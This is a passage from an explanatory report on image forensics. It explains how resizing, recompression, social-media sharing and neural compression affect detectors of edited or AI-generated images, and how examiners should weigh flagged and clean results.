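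AI tools that enlarge images can do similar damage. *TGIF2* tests Real-ESRGAN, a popular open-source tool that invents fine detail as it enlarges. The researchers enlarged spliced images fourfold and then shrank them to their original size, which left them looking much the same. CAT-Net's F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.07, and TruFor's from 0.78 to 0.22. Enlarging and shrinking with ordinary interpolation reduced CAT-Net's score only to 0.73, so most of its loss came from the redrawn detail.

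People use such programs to sharpen pictures, with no intention of hiding edits. Allen enlarged his prize-winning picture with Gigapixel AI after editing it in Photoshop. If Gigapixel AI replaced fine detail as thoroughly as Real-ESRGAN does, a localisation method would probably have missed the patches he repainted.

### What whole-image detectors respond to

Synthetic-image detectors give the whole picture a single score and can often recognise a photograph that a model has regenerated. The best of the 17 detectors tested in *TGIF2* separated edits by Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL from untouched photographs almost perfectly, but did worse on FLUX.1. However, the score could reflect either the new content or the decoder's effect on the rest of the image.

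Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, separated these two explanations using 30,000 matched sets of three images. Each set contains a photograph, the full output of an AI model that redrew part of it, and a copy of that output with the original pixels restored everywhere outside the edit. The third image is therefore a layer composite with a hard-edged mask. The second and third images contain the same generated content, so a detector that recognised it should flag both. The researchers saved all three as JPEGs with identical settings so that detectors could not tell them apart by file format.

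In a test of two commercial detectors on 1,000 images of each type, Hive Moderation's accuracy fell from 91 per cent to 55 per cent when the original background was restored, and Sightengine's fell from 93 per cent to 56 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Both detectors mostly failed by classifying edited images as genuine. Hive, for example, caught 83 per cent of the AI edits before the background was restored and 10 per cent afterwards.

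People also did worse after the exchange. In a study with 153 participants, accuracy on edited images fell from 64 to 56 per cent, with the largest drop on pictures of faces. Some participants had evidently noticed the slight changes the decoder made to faces outside the edited region.

Nebioglu and colleagues changed one factor at a time to find the cause. The table shows how often a 2023 research detector flagged each type of image.

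| Image | Flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph encoded and decoded, with no edit | 91% |
| AI edit, with the model's whole output | 89% |
| AI output with the photograph's pixels restored only inside the edit | 88% |
| AI edit with the photograph's pixels restored everywhere else | 11% |

The detector flagged pictures with no generated content if their background had been through the decoder, but it missed most pictures whose only generated content was the edit. Encoding and decoding the photograph produced 97 per cent of the measured shift in the background's frequency spectrum, and denoising the encoded image added less than 2 per cent.

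They explain the shift as a loss of fine, random variation. Let z be the compact code for a picture x. An autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) that minimises squared error learns to output the average of all pictures that fit the code, written E[x | z]. The law of total variance states that

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

so this average varies less than real pictures do. The code has little room for sensor noise, so most of the noise ends up in the last term and vanishes from the output. For example, if visible content contributes a variance of 9 at some fine frequency and sensor noise contributes 4, the photograph has a variance of 13 and the reconstruction at most 9. Real decoders train on other goals besides squared error, so the argument is only approximate. The researchers found that reconstruction errors also followed fine detail closely in SDXL and FLUX.1.

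The experiment mainly shows what these detectors measure, but it also matters directly in practice because common editing tools already composite this way. The researchers ran Photoshop's Generative Fill and two Stable Diffusion tools with settings that preserve the background, and did not alter the resulting images. The research detector was 57 to 58 per cent accurate on these images. It was 95 per cent accurate on images from one of the same tools at its default setting, which keeps the model's whole output.

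One detector, B-Free, could still recognise the generated content itself to some extent. After the exchange, it caught 99 per cent of edits that covered more than 40 per cent of the picture, but only 51 per cent of those that covered less than 5 per cent. It had caught 95 per cent of these small edits before the exchange, when the decoder's traces covered the whole picture.

The exchanged images are spliced edits, which CAT-Net and TruFor handled well in *TGIF2* before any recompression. Nebioglu and colleagues did not test either method on the exchanged images. They argue that sensor-noise methods fail on such images because the camera's noise is intact in the background. That may be true of a test that gives one result for the whole picture, but a block-by-block comparison should still show where the camera's noise pattern is missing, if the edited region is large enough and compression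 has not destroyed the noise.

Pandolfini and colleagues also found that whole-image detectors perform poorly on small edits. They trained three detectors only on photographs and fully generated images, then tested them on about 337,000 locally edited images. Each detector's score was the probability that it ranked an edited image above an untouched one. When the edit covered less than 5 per cent of the picture, all three scored close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Above 20 per cent, they improved substantially. The best detector did as well on edited images as on fully generated ones once the edit covered about 65 per cent of the picture.

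The paper's abstract describes full regeneration as reliably detectable, but in its pooled results the best detector scored 0.60 on fully regenerated edits and 0.71 on edits confined to a mask. Differences between generators probably explain much of this. The same detector scored 0.96 on Stable Diffusion 2's regenerated edits and 0.92 on SDXL's, but between 0.41 and 0.45 on all edits by the FLUX.1 models. The edits also differed in size, covering on average 56 per cent of the picture for four of the other tools and 5.5 per cent for FLUX.1.

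### Edits made by people

AI models made the edits in all these tests, but in the schoolteacher's case somebody may have edited the image by hand. For *REALEDIT*, Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) collected more than 57,000 examples from two Reddit forums where people ask others to retouch their pictures. Each example contains the original, the request and up to five edited versions by volunteers or paid editors. The images date from 2012 to 2021, so probably few of the edits were made with AI.

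The researchers worked with TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that detected AI-generated content. Adding the human edits to its detector's training data raised the F1 score by 14 percentage points. The score presumably measures how well the detector labels whole images, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector could outline an edit. The size of the gain suggests that a detector built for AI content can miss many manual edits until it has trained on them.

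The Reddit requests also mix very different kinds of edits. Some people wanted a stranger removed from the background, and others wanted better lighting or a scratched photograph repaired. A detector trained to label all of these as edited would learn to flag a brightened picture as well as one with a person removed. That would be a serious problem in a dispute over whether somebody changed what the picture shows.

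### When the starting image is already generated

All of these benchmarks start from photographs. *TGIF* and *TGIF2* use Flickr pictures, Nebioglu and colleagues use photographs of faces, streets, rooms and everyday scenes, and *REALEDIT* uses images people posted on Reddit before AI generators were common. Detectors' scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on traces that a generated image may lack. The table shows which traces editing should leave in three kinds of starting image. The first row agrees with the measurements above, and the other two are inferences from how the traces arise.

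| Starting image | After a spliced edit | After a fully regenerated edit |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG photograph | Old pixels have JPEG and camera traces, and new ones lack them | All pixels come from the editing model's decoder |
| Generated JPEG | Old pixels have JPEG traces, but the noise may be similar everywhere | The new decoder's pattern replaces the old one, and the JPEG traces disappear |
| Generated PNG | Only the decoder patterns, their alignment and the seam can differ | The new decoder's pattern replaces the old one |

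CAT-Net could do well on a spliced edit to a generated JPEG if the service that generated the image compressed it strongly enough and nobody compressed it much afterwards. On a generated PNG, the half of the network that examines DCT coefficients would have nothing to compare. TruFor would probably find a face pasted in from a photograph more easily than a patch made by the same generator as the rest of the image.

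Full regeneration should be the hardest case. In a photograph, it replaces camera traces with decoder traces, and many synthetic-image detectors respond strongly to that change. In a generated image, it replaces one decoder pattern with a similar one, or with the same one if the editor used the same model, so a synthetic-image detector would probably flag the picture both before and after the edit. The retrained localisation methods might also lose part of their cue if they rely on the difference between content the model invented and content it reconstructed from a photograph. These are inferences, and a second pass through a decoder could leave its own trace, as a second JPEG save does.

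The company in the schoolteacher's case could test this on its own system. It would generate a large set of pictures, leave half untouched, and edit the rest by hand and with common AI tools. It would upload them all to the social network and run the detectors on the downloaded copies. The untouched half is essential because the benchmark scores for localisation do not include false alarms. If a detector marked a region in 5 per cent of untouched pictures and in 10 per cent of edited ones, a marked region in the disputed picture would only double the odds that somebody had edited it.

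## What do ordinary re-saving, resizing and sharing do to the evidence?

Most disputed pictures have been through several programs before an examiner sees them. Harmless processing in these programs can leave marks that a detector mistakes for an edit, and it can also erase the marks of a real edit.

### One picture's route

Suppose a service delivers a generated 4,096 by 4,096 pixel image as a JPEG. The customer downloads it, crops and sharpens it in an editor, exports it as a new JPEG and posts it on a social network. Somebody else then takes a screenshot of the post. Downloading adds no trace if the app saves the delivered file unchanged, but some apps convert it first.

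In the editor, the customer trims 50 pixels from the top and left and 46 from the bottom and right, leaving an image of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels. The remaining pixels keep their values, so their noise survives, and so do the clusters of coefficients around multiples of the old quantisation steps. But 50 is not a multiple of 8, so the old JPEG grid will be out of line with the grid from the next JPEG save. Any decoder pattern that repeats every 8 pixels shifts with the old grid.

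Sharpening changes almost every pixel. One simple filter doubles each pixel's value and subtracts the average of the 3-by-3 square around it, which multiplies noise by about 1.9 if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. The filter also weakens the old JPEG trace, because 28 of the 64 pixels in a block lie on its edge, where the filter mixes in values from neighbouring blocks. If someone sharpens only a face, a noise map will show it with nearly twice the noise of its surroundings, much as if it had been pasted in.

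The export adds a second JPEG grid. At quality 95 the quantisation steps are small, so this save removes little, and an examiner with the exported file might still find the first grid.

Uploading an image to a social network does most of the damage to the evidence. According to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025), social networks typically convert the format, shrink pictures above a limit such as 2,048 pixels, apply enhancement filters and save as JPEG. Shrinking 4,000 pixels to 2,048 makes the old 8-pixel blocks about 4.1 pixels wide and merges roughly four old pixels into each new one. This erases most of both earlier grids, halves independent noise and removes the finest patterns left by the decoder. The final save then adds a new, usually coarser grid, whose block edges can cause detectors to report forgery falsely.

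A screenshot records the picture at the size the screen displays it. If a phone 1,170 pixels wide shows the whole picture, the network's blocks shrink to about 4.6 pixels and its grid largely disappears too. If the screen shows the picture pixel for pixel, the grid survives, but its position depends on where the picture was on the screen. Many devices save screenshots as PNGs, so after three JPEG saves the file may give the same test result as a PNG that has never been a JPEG. The screenshot may also include the app's buttons, which a localisation method could correctly mark as foreign although nobody altered the picture.

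### An edit before or after the downscale

Suppose the customer also pastes a photographed face with a noise level of 4 into the generated scene, which has a noise level of 1. The network's downscale halves both, so the face still has four times the noise of the scene. But the JPEG save that follows has fixed quantisation steps. At quality 75, a typical step for a medium-fine pattern is 20, so in a plain area a coefficient rounds to zero unless noise pushes it beyond 10 in either direction. Noise of 4 pushes about one coefficient in 80 past that limit, and noise of 2 about one in 1.7 million. After the downscale, the save therefore sets nearly all these coefficients to zero inside and outside the face, and the difference in noise disappears at that frequency.

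The evidence is much better if somebody downloads the network's copy, pastes in the face and saves the result at quality 90. The network's quantisation step for a block's average level was 8 and the last save's is 3, so the untouched blocks show the gaps that double compression leaves and the face does not. Posting the altered picture on the same network removes most of this advantage. The picture is already at the size limit, so the network probably will not resize it, and it will save it at quality 75 again. The company says that somebody edited the schoolteacher's picture before posting it. That order leaves the least evidence in the network's file.

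Uluirmak and Kurban (2026), in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, measured the effect of processing after an edit. They made 25,624 images from 2,485 photographs with a dominant subject, mostly by replacing or changing the background. They then processed edited and unedited test images the same way, shrinking them to 50–90 per cent of their size, saving them as JPEGs at qualities from 60 to 85, enlarging them again and sharpening some.

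The processing lowered TruFor's AUC, the chance that it ranks an edited picture above an unedited one, from 0.717 to 0.609. It lowered the AUC of Mesorch, another localisation method, only from 0.742 to 0.716. After training on the new collection, which included some images processed the same way, Mesorch scored 0.946 on images before the processing and 0.933 after it. Training can therefore protect a detector against processing that its developers anticipated, as long as some trace of the edit survives.

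### Harmless processing that looks like an edit

For each kind of edit, Uluirmak and Kurban also put unedited photographs through the same processing as controls. One control imitates AI editing tools by passing the photograph through a generator's encoder and decoder and then restoring the original pixels of the subject. The synthetic-image detector B-Free flagged 35 per cent of the untouched photographs and 94 per cent of these controls. When an AI tool had added or removed one object, B-Free gave the edited picture a higher score than its unedited control only 11 per cent of the time. B-Free was responding to the decoder's traces, as Nebioglu and colleagues found with other detectors.

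TruFor also flagged many unedited pictures. At the threshold that best separated edited from unedited images in a validation set, it flagged 60 per cent of edited images and 29 per cent of unedited ones, so a flag only doubled the odds of an edit. The retrained Mesorch flagged 87 per cent of edited images and 5 per cent of unedited ones, so its flag multiplied the odds by about 16. These rates come from edited photographs, and an examiner would have to measure them again on generated images.

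Re-saving can also push a detector's score in a consistent direction. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, define the score shift as

Δ = C(T(x)) − C(x)

where C(x) is the score of image x, from 0 (photographed) to 1 (generated), and T is a transformation such as a JPEG save. If T merely destroys traces, photographs and generated images should both move towards 0.5, in opposite directions. If both groups move the same way, the detector is biased.

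To show how this happens, they trained one detector on compressed photographs and uncompressed generated images, and another with the formats reversed. Re-saving lowered the first detector's scores by 0.49 for photographs and 0.57 for generated images, averaged over a range of JPEG qualities. It raised the second detector's scores by 0.62 and 0.25, respectively. They found similar biases in published detectors. Of the six they tested, JPEG compression pushed two towards "photographed", while stronger WebP compression pushed another towards "generated".

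Ricker and colleagues warn that such biases make detectors easier to evade, and other work shows that people can deliberately remove or imitate forensic traces. The presence or absence of a trace is therefore weaker evidence when a skilled adversary may have altered the image.

### Re-saving a picture at seven qualities

*Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis* (Mandala, 2026) extends error level analysis into an automatic test. The test saves the suspect picture at seven quality settings from 30 to 95 and subtracts each copy from the picture. It also divides the differences at one quality by those at another. This reduces the effect of texture, which makes a single error level image misleading. A classifier combines 405 measurements into one score for the whole picture.

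Mandala tested the program on CASIA v2.0, a widely used collection of edited and authentic pictures. About 60 per cent of the edited pictures are TIFF files and none of the authentic ones are, so a program that only checked whether a file was a TIFF reached an AUC of 0.80. The main test therefore used only the JPEGs, 7,437 authentic and 2,064 edited. The full method scored 0.990, while using only the differences at a single JPEG quality scored 0.806. Ordinary processing of the pictures before the test lowered the score.

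| Processing before the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.990 |
| Light blur | 0.962 |
| Shrinking to three quarters of the width and height | 0.937 |
| Shrinking to half the width and height | 0.896 |
| Strong blur | 0.894 |

Re-saving did more harm. The method scored 0.971 on the whole collection, including TIFFs. Converting every picture to JPEG lowered the score to 0.952 at quality 95 and 0.835 at quality 85.

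The results may not carry over to larger pictures, because the program first shrinks anything more than 1,024 pixels wide or high. CASIA's pictures measure only 320 by 240 to 800 by 600 pixels, according to Berthet and Dugelay in *AI-Based Compression*, so this step should not have affected the main test. But the program would shrink the 2,048-pixel network copy by half, erasing much of the compression history before measuring it.

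The classifier may also be detecting something other than the edit. It scored 0.992 on CASIA's cloned regions but 0.499 on another collection, where cloning had left the compression uniform. Mandala concludes that CASIA's editing process left extra compression marks. Harmless processing in the same editor might leave similar marks, and the main test had no controls like Uluirmak and Kurban's to rule this out. Mandala says the method does not cover fully generated images without a mixed compression history and gives uninformative results on pictures that have only ever been PNGs.

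### One image, eight encoding histories

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) studies generated photographs in product reviews, which customers could use to claim refunds. Its collection of 186,527 images includes 16,776 generated ones. The genuine photographs arrived as WebP files, and the generated ones were JPEGs.

The researchers' first detector scored 0.9999 on a measure that reaches 1 when every generated image ranks above every genuine one. The score fell to 0.7254 when they converted the generated test images to WebP, so the detector had mostly learned to recognise the format. They then trained a new detector with the generated images converted to WebP, but it caught only 24.7 per cent of generated images in their original formats because it had learned to recognise the researchers' own conversion. Saving both generated and genuine images to WebP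 in the same way as the last step largely solved the problem.

Kuturin and colleagues then passed 1,500 genuine and 1,500 generated test files through eight encoding histories, which ranged from one WebP save to JPEG at quality 50. For each image, they measured how far the improved detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1, moved across the eight versions. The median movement was 0.0001, but the scores of a quarter of the images moved by 0.99 or more, and 33.0 per cent of images crossed the decision threshold under at least one history. Among the generated images, 59.1 per cent crossed it, which implies that about 7 per cent of the genuine ones did.

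This detector classifies whole images as genuine or generated, so the crossings are not false reports of editing. But the same instability could mislead an expert in the schoolteacher's case. If the expert compared the network's copy with fresh samples from the company's generator, a difference in scores might come from the network's encoding rather than from an edit. Posting the samples on the same network first would largely remove the difference caused by encoding.

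### Social networks and photographed screens

The effect of sharing also depends on the platform. *CBDiff* (2025) compares methods for locating edits in pictures shared on social networks. On one collection, CAT-Net's F1 score was 0.63 after Facebook and 0.14 after WeChat. The corresponding scores were 0.92 and 0.85 on a second collection, and 0.15 and 0.19 on a third. An examiner therefore needs error rates for the platform in question and for pictures similar to the disputed one.

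Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 10,000 photographs and 10,000 generated images through social and messaging platforms, including WhatsApp, X and Instagram, two to six times each. Of the 17 synthetic-image detectors they tested, 14 then recognised fewer of the generated images. The share recognised fell by 97 percentage points for one detector and by less than one point for another.

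They also printed the pictures or displayed them on a screen or projector, then scanned or photographed the result. One detector recognised about 90 per cent of the generated images both before and after online sharing, but only 1.4 per cent after this treatment. It classified 99 per cent of genuine photographs correctly, so it was labelling almost everything as genuine. One likely reason is that a photograph of a screen contains real sensor noise, even when the screen shows a generated image. A screenshot should do less damage because it involves no camera, although it often resizes the picture.

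### JPEG AI

JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, compresses pictures with neural networks. An encoder turns the picture into a compact code of rounded numbers, and a decoder turns that code back into pixels. Stable Diffusion's last step similarly decodes a compact code into pixels, and both decoders leave regular patterns when they enlarge the code. Re-saving a generated PNG as JPEG AI would therefore affect the evidence much as an edit that regenerates the whole image does, even though nobody had changed what the picture shows.

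*Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues, 2024) tested nine versions of synthetic-image detectors on pictures before and after JPEG AI compression. The table gives results for the most sensitive version. At 0.12 bits per pixel, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture takes up about 16 kilobytes.

| File | Photographs flagged as generated | Generated images missed |
|---|---|---|
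| Original | 13% | 2% |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | 99% | 0% |
| JPEG AI, 1 bit per pixel | 97% | 0% |
| Ordinary JPEG, quality 95 | 3% | 95% |
| Ordinary JPEG, quality 65 | 0% | 100% |

JPEG AI caused false alarms by adding decoder patterns to genuine photographs, while ordinary JPEG caused missed detections by removing the patterns that this detector used. The other detectors performed better under mild JPEG AI compression. At 1 bit per pixel, five of the nine flagged at most 8 per cent of photographs.

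JPEG AI compression also made TruFor both miss parts of pasted regions and mark areas that nobody had touched. TruFor's average F1 score fell from 0.66 to 0.37 at the strongest compression, but only to 0.58 after ordinary JPEG at quality 65. Berthet and Dugelay had seen a similar effect in a small test on 50 pictures. An earlier neural compressor reduced CAT-Net's F1 score from 0.79 to 0.12, while ordinary JPEG reduced it to between 0.32 and 0.43.

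Retraining helped only partly. Cannas and colleagues retrained one detector with JPEG AI versions of a fifth of its training images. Its false-alarm rate fell from 96 to 65 per cent on the most strongly compressed photographs, and from 32 to 16 per cent at 1 bit per pixel.

A better approach may be to recognise JPEG AI directly, so that an examiner can allow for it. Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025), in *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, propose measurements for this purpose. One uses the fact that JPEG AI stores colour at half resolution, which makes fine variations in red, green and blue more alike. Let r, g and b be the noise residuals of the three colours along a row of pixels. The method calculates

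ρ = ⟨|r − g|, |g − b|⟩ / (‖r − g‖ · ‖g − b‖)

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two rows value by value and adds up the products, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a row treated as a vector. JPEG AI raises ρ, and so, to a smaller extent, does ordinary JPEG. With the most accurate version of this measure, a classifier distinguished JPEG AI pictures from uncompressed ones with 71 to 86 per cent accuracy, depending on how strong the compression was.

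To detect a second JPEG AI save, Bergmann and colleagues compress the suspect picture three more times and track how much it changes, because each save changes it less than the one before. A classifier was 92 per cent accurate on an equal mix of pictures saved once at 0.75 bits per pixel and pictures saved first at 0.12 and then at 0.75. When the first save was at 1 or 2 bits per pixel, accuracy fell to 51 or 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, because stronger compression in the second save usually erases the traces of a weaker first one, as with ordinary JPEG. The method also confused strongly compressed single saves with double ones, and was 46.5 per cent accurate on an equal mix of pictures saved once at 0.12 bits per pixel and double-compressed pictures.

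The most accurate cue depends on rounding. JPEG AI rounds its internal code, while image generators do not. The method passes the suspect picture through a neural encoder and compares each channel y of the resulting code with a copy [y] rounded to whole numbers:

φ = ⟨y, [y]⟩ / (‖y‖ · ‖[y]‖)

Strong JPEG AI compression sets whole channels to zero, which lowers the average φ. A classifier trained on these values distinguished photographs saved as JPEG AI from generated images with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy, depending on the compression strength. Its accuracy also varied with the generator and was about 95 to 98 per cent for Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, but 84 per cent for Adobe Firefly and 54 per cent, little better than guessing, for an older generator, GLIDE.

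None of these generated images had been through JPEG AI. If somebody re-saved one in that format, the classifier would probably mistake it for a compressed photograph. Signs of rounding could still help in a dispute over alteration. If a picture's decoder pattern did not match the generator that supposedly made it, they would suggest that a JPEG AI save, rather than an AI edit, had replaced the pattern.

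## What does it prove when no trace of editing is found?

If an examiner runs several tests on the network's copy of the schoolteacher's picture and finds no trace of editing, the result seems to favour the customer, because the company says somebody edited the picture. How strongly it favours the customer depends on how often the same tests would have detected an edit if there had been one.

Thompson and Scurich (2018) argue in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", often used to dismiss clean results, can mislead. They call a failure to find a trace after looking for it "negative forensic evidence". Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use probability theory in *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'* to work out when absence of evidence is evidence of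 absence.

In one of their examples, a man is accused of attacking a woman who spat several times on her attacker's face and T-shirt. Police arrest him 20 minutes later in the same shirt, and the laboratory finds only his own DNA on it. This supports his denial, because the spitting would probably have left some of her DNA. If he had changed his shirt straight after the attack, the result would mean nothing, because the new shirt would be clean whether or not he was guilty. A double-compression test has much the same problem with a picture that the service delivered as a PNG, because it would probably find no trace whether or not the picture had been edited.

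### The odds after a clean result

Let d be the share of altered images that a test flags, and f the share of unaltered images that it wrongly flags. The test passes 1 − d of the altered images and 1 − f of the unaltered ones. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

where the odds are the probability that the image is unaltered divided by the probability that it is altered.

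The table assumes even odds before the test and an f of 0.05. It also assumes that the test flags 90 per cent of spliced edits but only 5 per cent of fully regenerated ones, so it cannot tell a regenerated edit from an untouched image. These rates are illustrative, but current localisation methods show a similar gap on photographs.

| Possible edits | d | Factor | Probability that the image is unaltered |
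|---|---|---|---|
| All spliced | 0.90 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 90% spliced, 10% regenerated | 0.815 | 5.1 | 84% |
| Half of each | 0.475 | 1.8 | 64% |
| All regenerated | 0.05 | 1 | 50% |

If only a tenth of edits are regenerated, the factor falls by almost half. Detecting spliced edits better would not help much, because even catching all of them would raise the factor to only 10 in the second row and 2 in the third.

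Separating the two kinds of edit makes the third row easier to interpret. Before the test, the probabilities are 50 per cent for an unaltered image, 25 per cent for a spliced edit and 25 per cent for a regenerated edit. After a clean result, they are 64, 3 and 32 per cent. The clean result nearly rules out a spliced edit but makes a regenerated edit more likely.

The mix of layered and regenerated edits therefore matters as much as the quality of the test. The examiner can't determine that mix from the image, because a regenerated edit of a generated image looks like any other generator output. It has to be inferred from the circumstances, such as whether the customer used a layer editor or a chat-based tool that redraws the whole picture. A published detection rate doesn't solve this, because it depends on the mix the researchers chose for their benchmark.

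The rates also vary with the condition of the image. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) tested a method for matching photographs to cameras, which missed the correct camera about one time in seven when the questioned photograph was under-exposed and more often when it was over-exposed. One remedy was to build the camera's reference pattern from similarly exposed photographs. Likewise, d and f for the schoolteacher's picture could be measured on test images posted to the same social network.

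### What a flag is worth

When a test flags an image, the odds that it was altered rise by a factor of d/f. If half the edits are of each kind, that factor is 0.475/0.05, or 9.5, which turns even odds into a 90 per cent probability of alteration. A clean result from the same test raises the odds that the image was not altered by a factor of only 1.8.

A flag is convincing if false alarms are rare, while a clean result is convincing if misses are rare. Halving the false-alarm rate f to 0.025 doubles the value of a flag to 19 but raises the value of a clean result only from 1.81 to 1.86. The company can measure false alarms on its own untouched output, but it can measure misses only for the kinds of edit it thinks to try.

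False alarms caused by harmless processing also count towards f. At TruFor's rate of 29 per cent, a flag would raise the odds that the image was altered by a factor of only 1.6.

Even a reliable detection shows only that some processing took place. Böhme and Kirchner write that forensic detectors "cannot (and should not)" decide whether an image is authentic in a non-technical sense. The same operation can be legitimate in one setting and deceptive in another. Almost all art directors, for example, adjust exposure and colour before printing a picture.

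An examiner therefore still has to tie a local inconsistency to a change in what the picture shows. A mark in the corner where an app adds its logo would not matter to the schoolteacher, but one that follows the outline of the face would matter more. Sharpening the face could also produce that mark, though. The photograph the face was copied from, or an earlier copy of the whole picture, would be much better evidence.

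Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected images that had circulated as evidence for public claims in *WildAIGC-Bench*. They note that small edits may come to light only when a reporter finds the original. In one case, somebody submitted an edited photograph as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. The original shows two parked vehicles missing from the edited version.

### What examiners may say

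The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) writes guidance for forensic laboratories, mainly in the United States. According to its *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (version 2.0, March 2025), it is impossible to "prove a negative result", but a thorough examination can support the opinion that manipulation is unlikely. That opinion would be reasonable in the first row of the table, where the probability of an alteration is about 10 per cent, but hard to defend in the third, where it is 36 per cent.

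SWGDE also warns that someone can alter a single still image in ways a trained examiner may not detect, so it recommends examining a series of images of the same subject, or a video. A dispute about a generated image often involves only one picture. The company might supply others from the same conversation, but an edit regenerated with the same model could match those too.

SWGDE and OSAC both say that examiners should not report numerical probabilities without a proper scientific foundation. The percentages in the table lack that foundation because they rest on illustrative rates and an assumed mix. An examiner who had measured the rates on suitable images could report them separately for each kind of edit, stating for example that the test flags 90 of every 100 spliced edits, 5 of every 100 regenerated edits and 5 of every 100 untouched images. The court could then judge which kind of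 edit was plausible.

SWGDE suggests starting from two propositions, that the image is authentic and that it is not. These are too vague for a generated image, because a made-up scene is inauthentic in the ordinary sense even if nobody has touched the file. A clearer first proposition would be that the picture shows what the service delivered. The alternative, that it was edited, could be split into edits made by splicing and edits made by regeneration.

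According to SWGDE, it is relevant whether someone had access to the image and the time, skill and software to alter it. These facts directly affect what mix of edits to expect. But SWGDE also advises laboratories to withhold irrelevant information from examiners to limit bias. For example, an examiner may need to know which editing tools were on the customer's laptop, but not that the customer has a criminal record.

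OSAC's scale of opinions includes "inconclusive", for cases where the evidence is insufficient or the image is unsuitable for the examination. This would often suit the network's copy of the schoolteacher's picture better than "no evidence of manipulation". If the network's processing would have erased any traces of editing, reporting "no evidence of manipulation" could lead a judge to think the test supported the customer.

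European practice puts more emphasis on the ratio of two probabilities, which is the factor in the table. According to *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), which deals with fake speech, the examiner reports how much more probable the findings are under one proposition than under the other, and the court sets the threshold for a decision, considering the other evidence and the consequences of a mistake. A guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) also allows examiners to express the strength of the evidence in words.

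Krätzer's (2025) dissertation on media forensics builds on ENFSI manuals and the code of practice of Germany's federal information security office. Its requirements cover the conditions for using a method and the reasons for re-evaluating it. For image generators, a new decoder version would be one such reason.

### Combining and calibrating tests

Examiners rarely rely on one test. *Establishing Criteria for the Authentication of Digital Imagery* (Anderson, Grigoras and Smith, 2013) describes combining several techniques to decide whether an image contains traces of manipulation. Boato and colleagues want software to choose and combine the tests, report a confidence level, and give no answer when the evidence is weak or contradictory.

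Combining tests helps only to the extent that they miss different edits. The next table covers the case where no test flags anything. It keeps the earlier rates, even odds and an equal mix of edits, and assumes that the tests' errors are independent for images of the same kind.

| Tests with a clean result | Factor | Probability that the image is unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.8 | 64% |
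| Two tests with the same blind spot | 2.0 | 66% |
| Ten tests with the same blind spot | 2.0 | 67% |
| One test, plus one that flags 50% of regenerated and 5% of spliced edits | 3.2 | 76% |

The second test in the last row misses half the edits it is designed to find, but it adds more evidence than nine more tests of the first kind would. An examiner who overlooked the shared blind spot might multiply ten factors of 1.8 and get a 99.7 per cent probability that the image is unaltered. Adding tests also produces more false alarms. With ten tests that each have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 40 per cent of untouched images would trigger at least one.

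In practice, detectors often miss the same images. Yu and colleagues ran 24 detectors on 600 images that AI had generated or edited and on 638 photographs. At least three quarters of the detectors classified 37 per cent of the AI images as real. Switching to a different family of detector caught some of the missed images, but many were still missed. On average, the ten conventional detectors flagged 28 per cent of the AI images and 12 per cent of the photographs, so a "real" result multiplied the odds that a picture was a photograph by only about 1.2. The detectors were testing for AI involvement rather than later alteration, but the odds are calculated the same way when a test finds no trace of editing.

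General-purpose AI models did better, partly because they also used information about events. Kimi-K3's response to a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire included the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire, as well as irregularities in the letters and flames. Evidence from outside the image can catch what pixel tests all miss. It would be less useful for an invented scene that neither side believes took place.

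Combining several tests badly can be worse than using one good test. *FRAME* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averaged the results of traditional tests for compression, noise and cloning. On one collection of edited pictures, the average had a 0.574 chance of ranking an edited picture above an authentic one, compared with 0.612 for the best single test. Tests that had no relevant trace to measure weakened the average. A trained program that chose and weighted tests for each picture reached 0.741.

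That program must be told which type of manipulation is suspected, which an examiner often does not know. Zhao and colleagues also say that its tests rely on camera-related traces that generated or AI-filled content may lack. If the schoolteacher's picture lacks those traces, choosing well among the tests would not help.

Calibration converts a detector's score into a factor that multiplies the odds of alteration and matches the detector's actual record. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* describes a method that assumes normally distributed scores and reduces to a straight line, C(s) = as + b, where s is the score and C is the natural logarithm of the factor. Suppose untouched images score 0.2 on average and altered ones 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The line is then C(s) = 20s − 6. A score of 0.4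 gives C = 2, so it multiplies the odds of alteration by e², or about 7.4, even though it is below the midpoint of the scale.

The line is valid only if it was fitted to images that resemble the disputed one. Boato and colleagues say that developers rarely calibrate forensic scores and that little is known about how the scores behave on unfamiliar images.

Allowing a detector to return "undecided" prevents some errors, but it can't distinguish a regenerated edit from an untouched image if both get the same scores, because any rule for abstaining will treat them alike.

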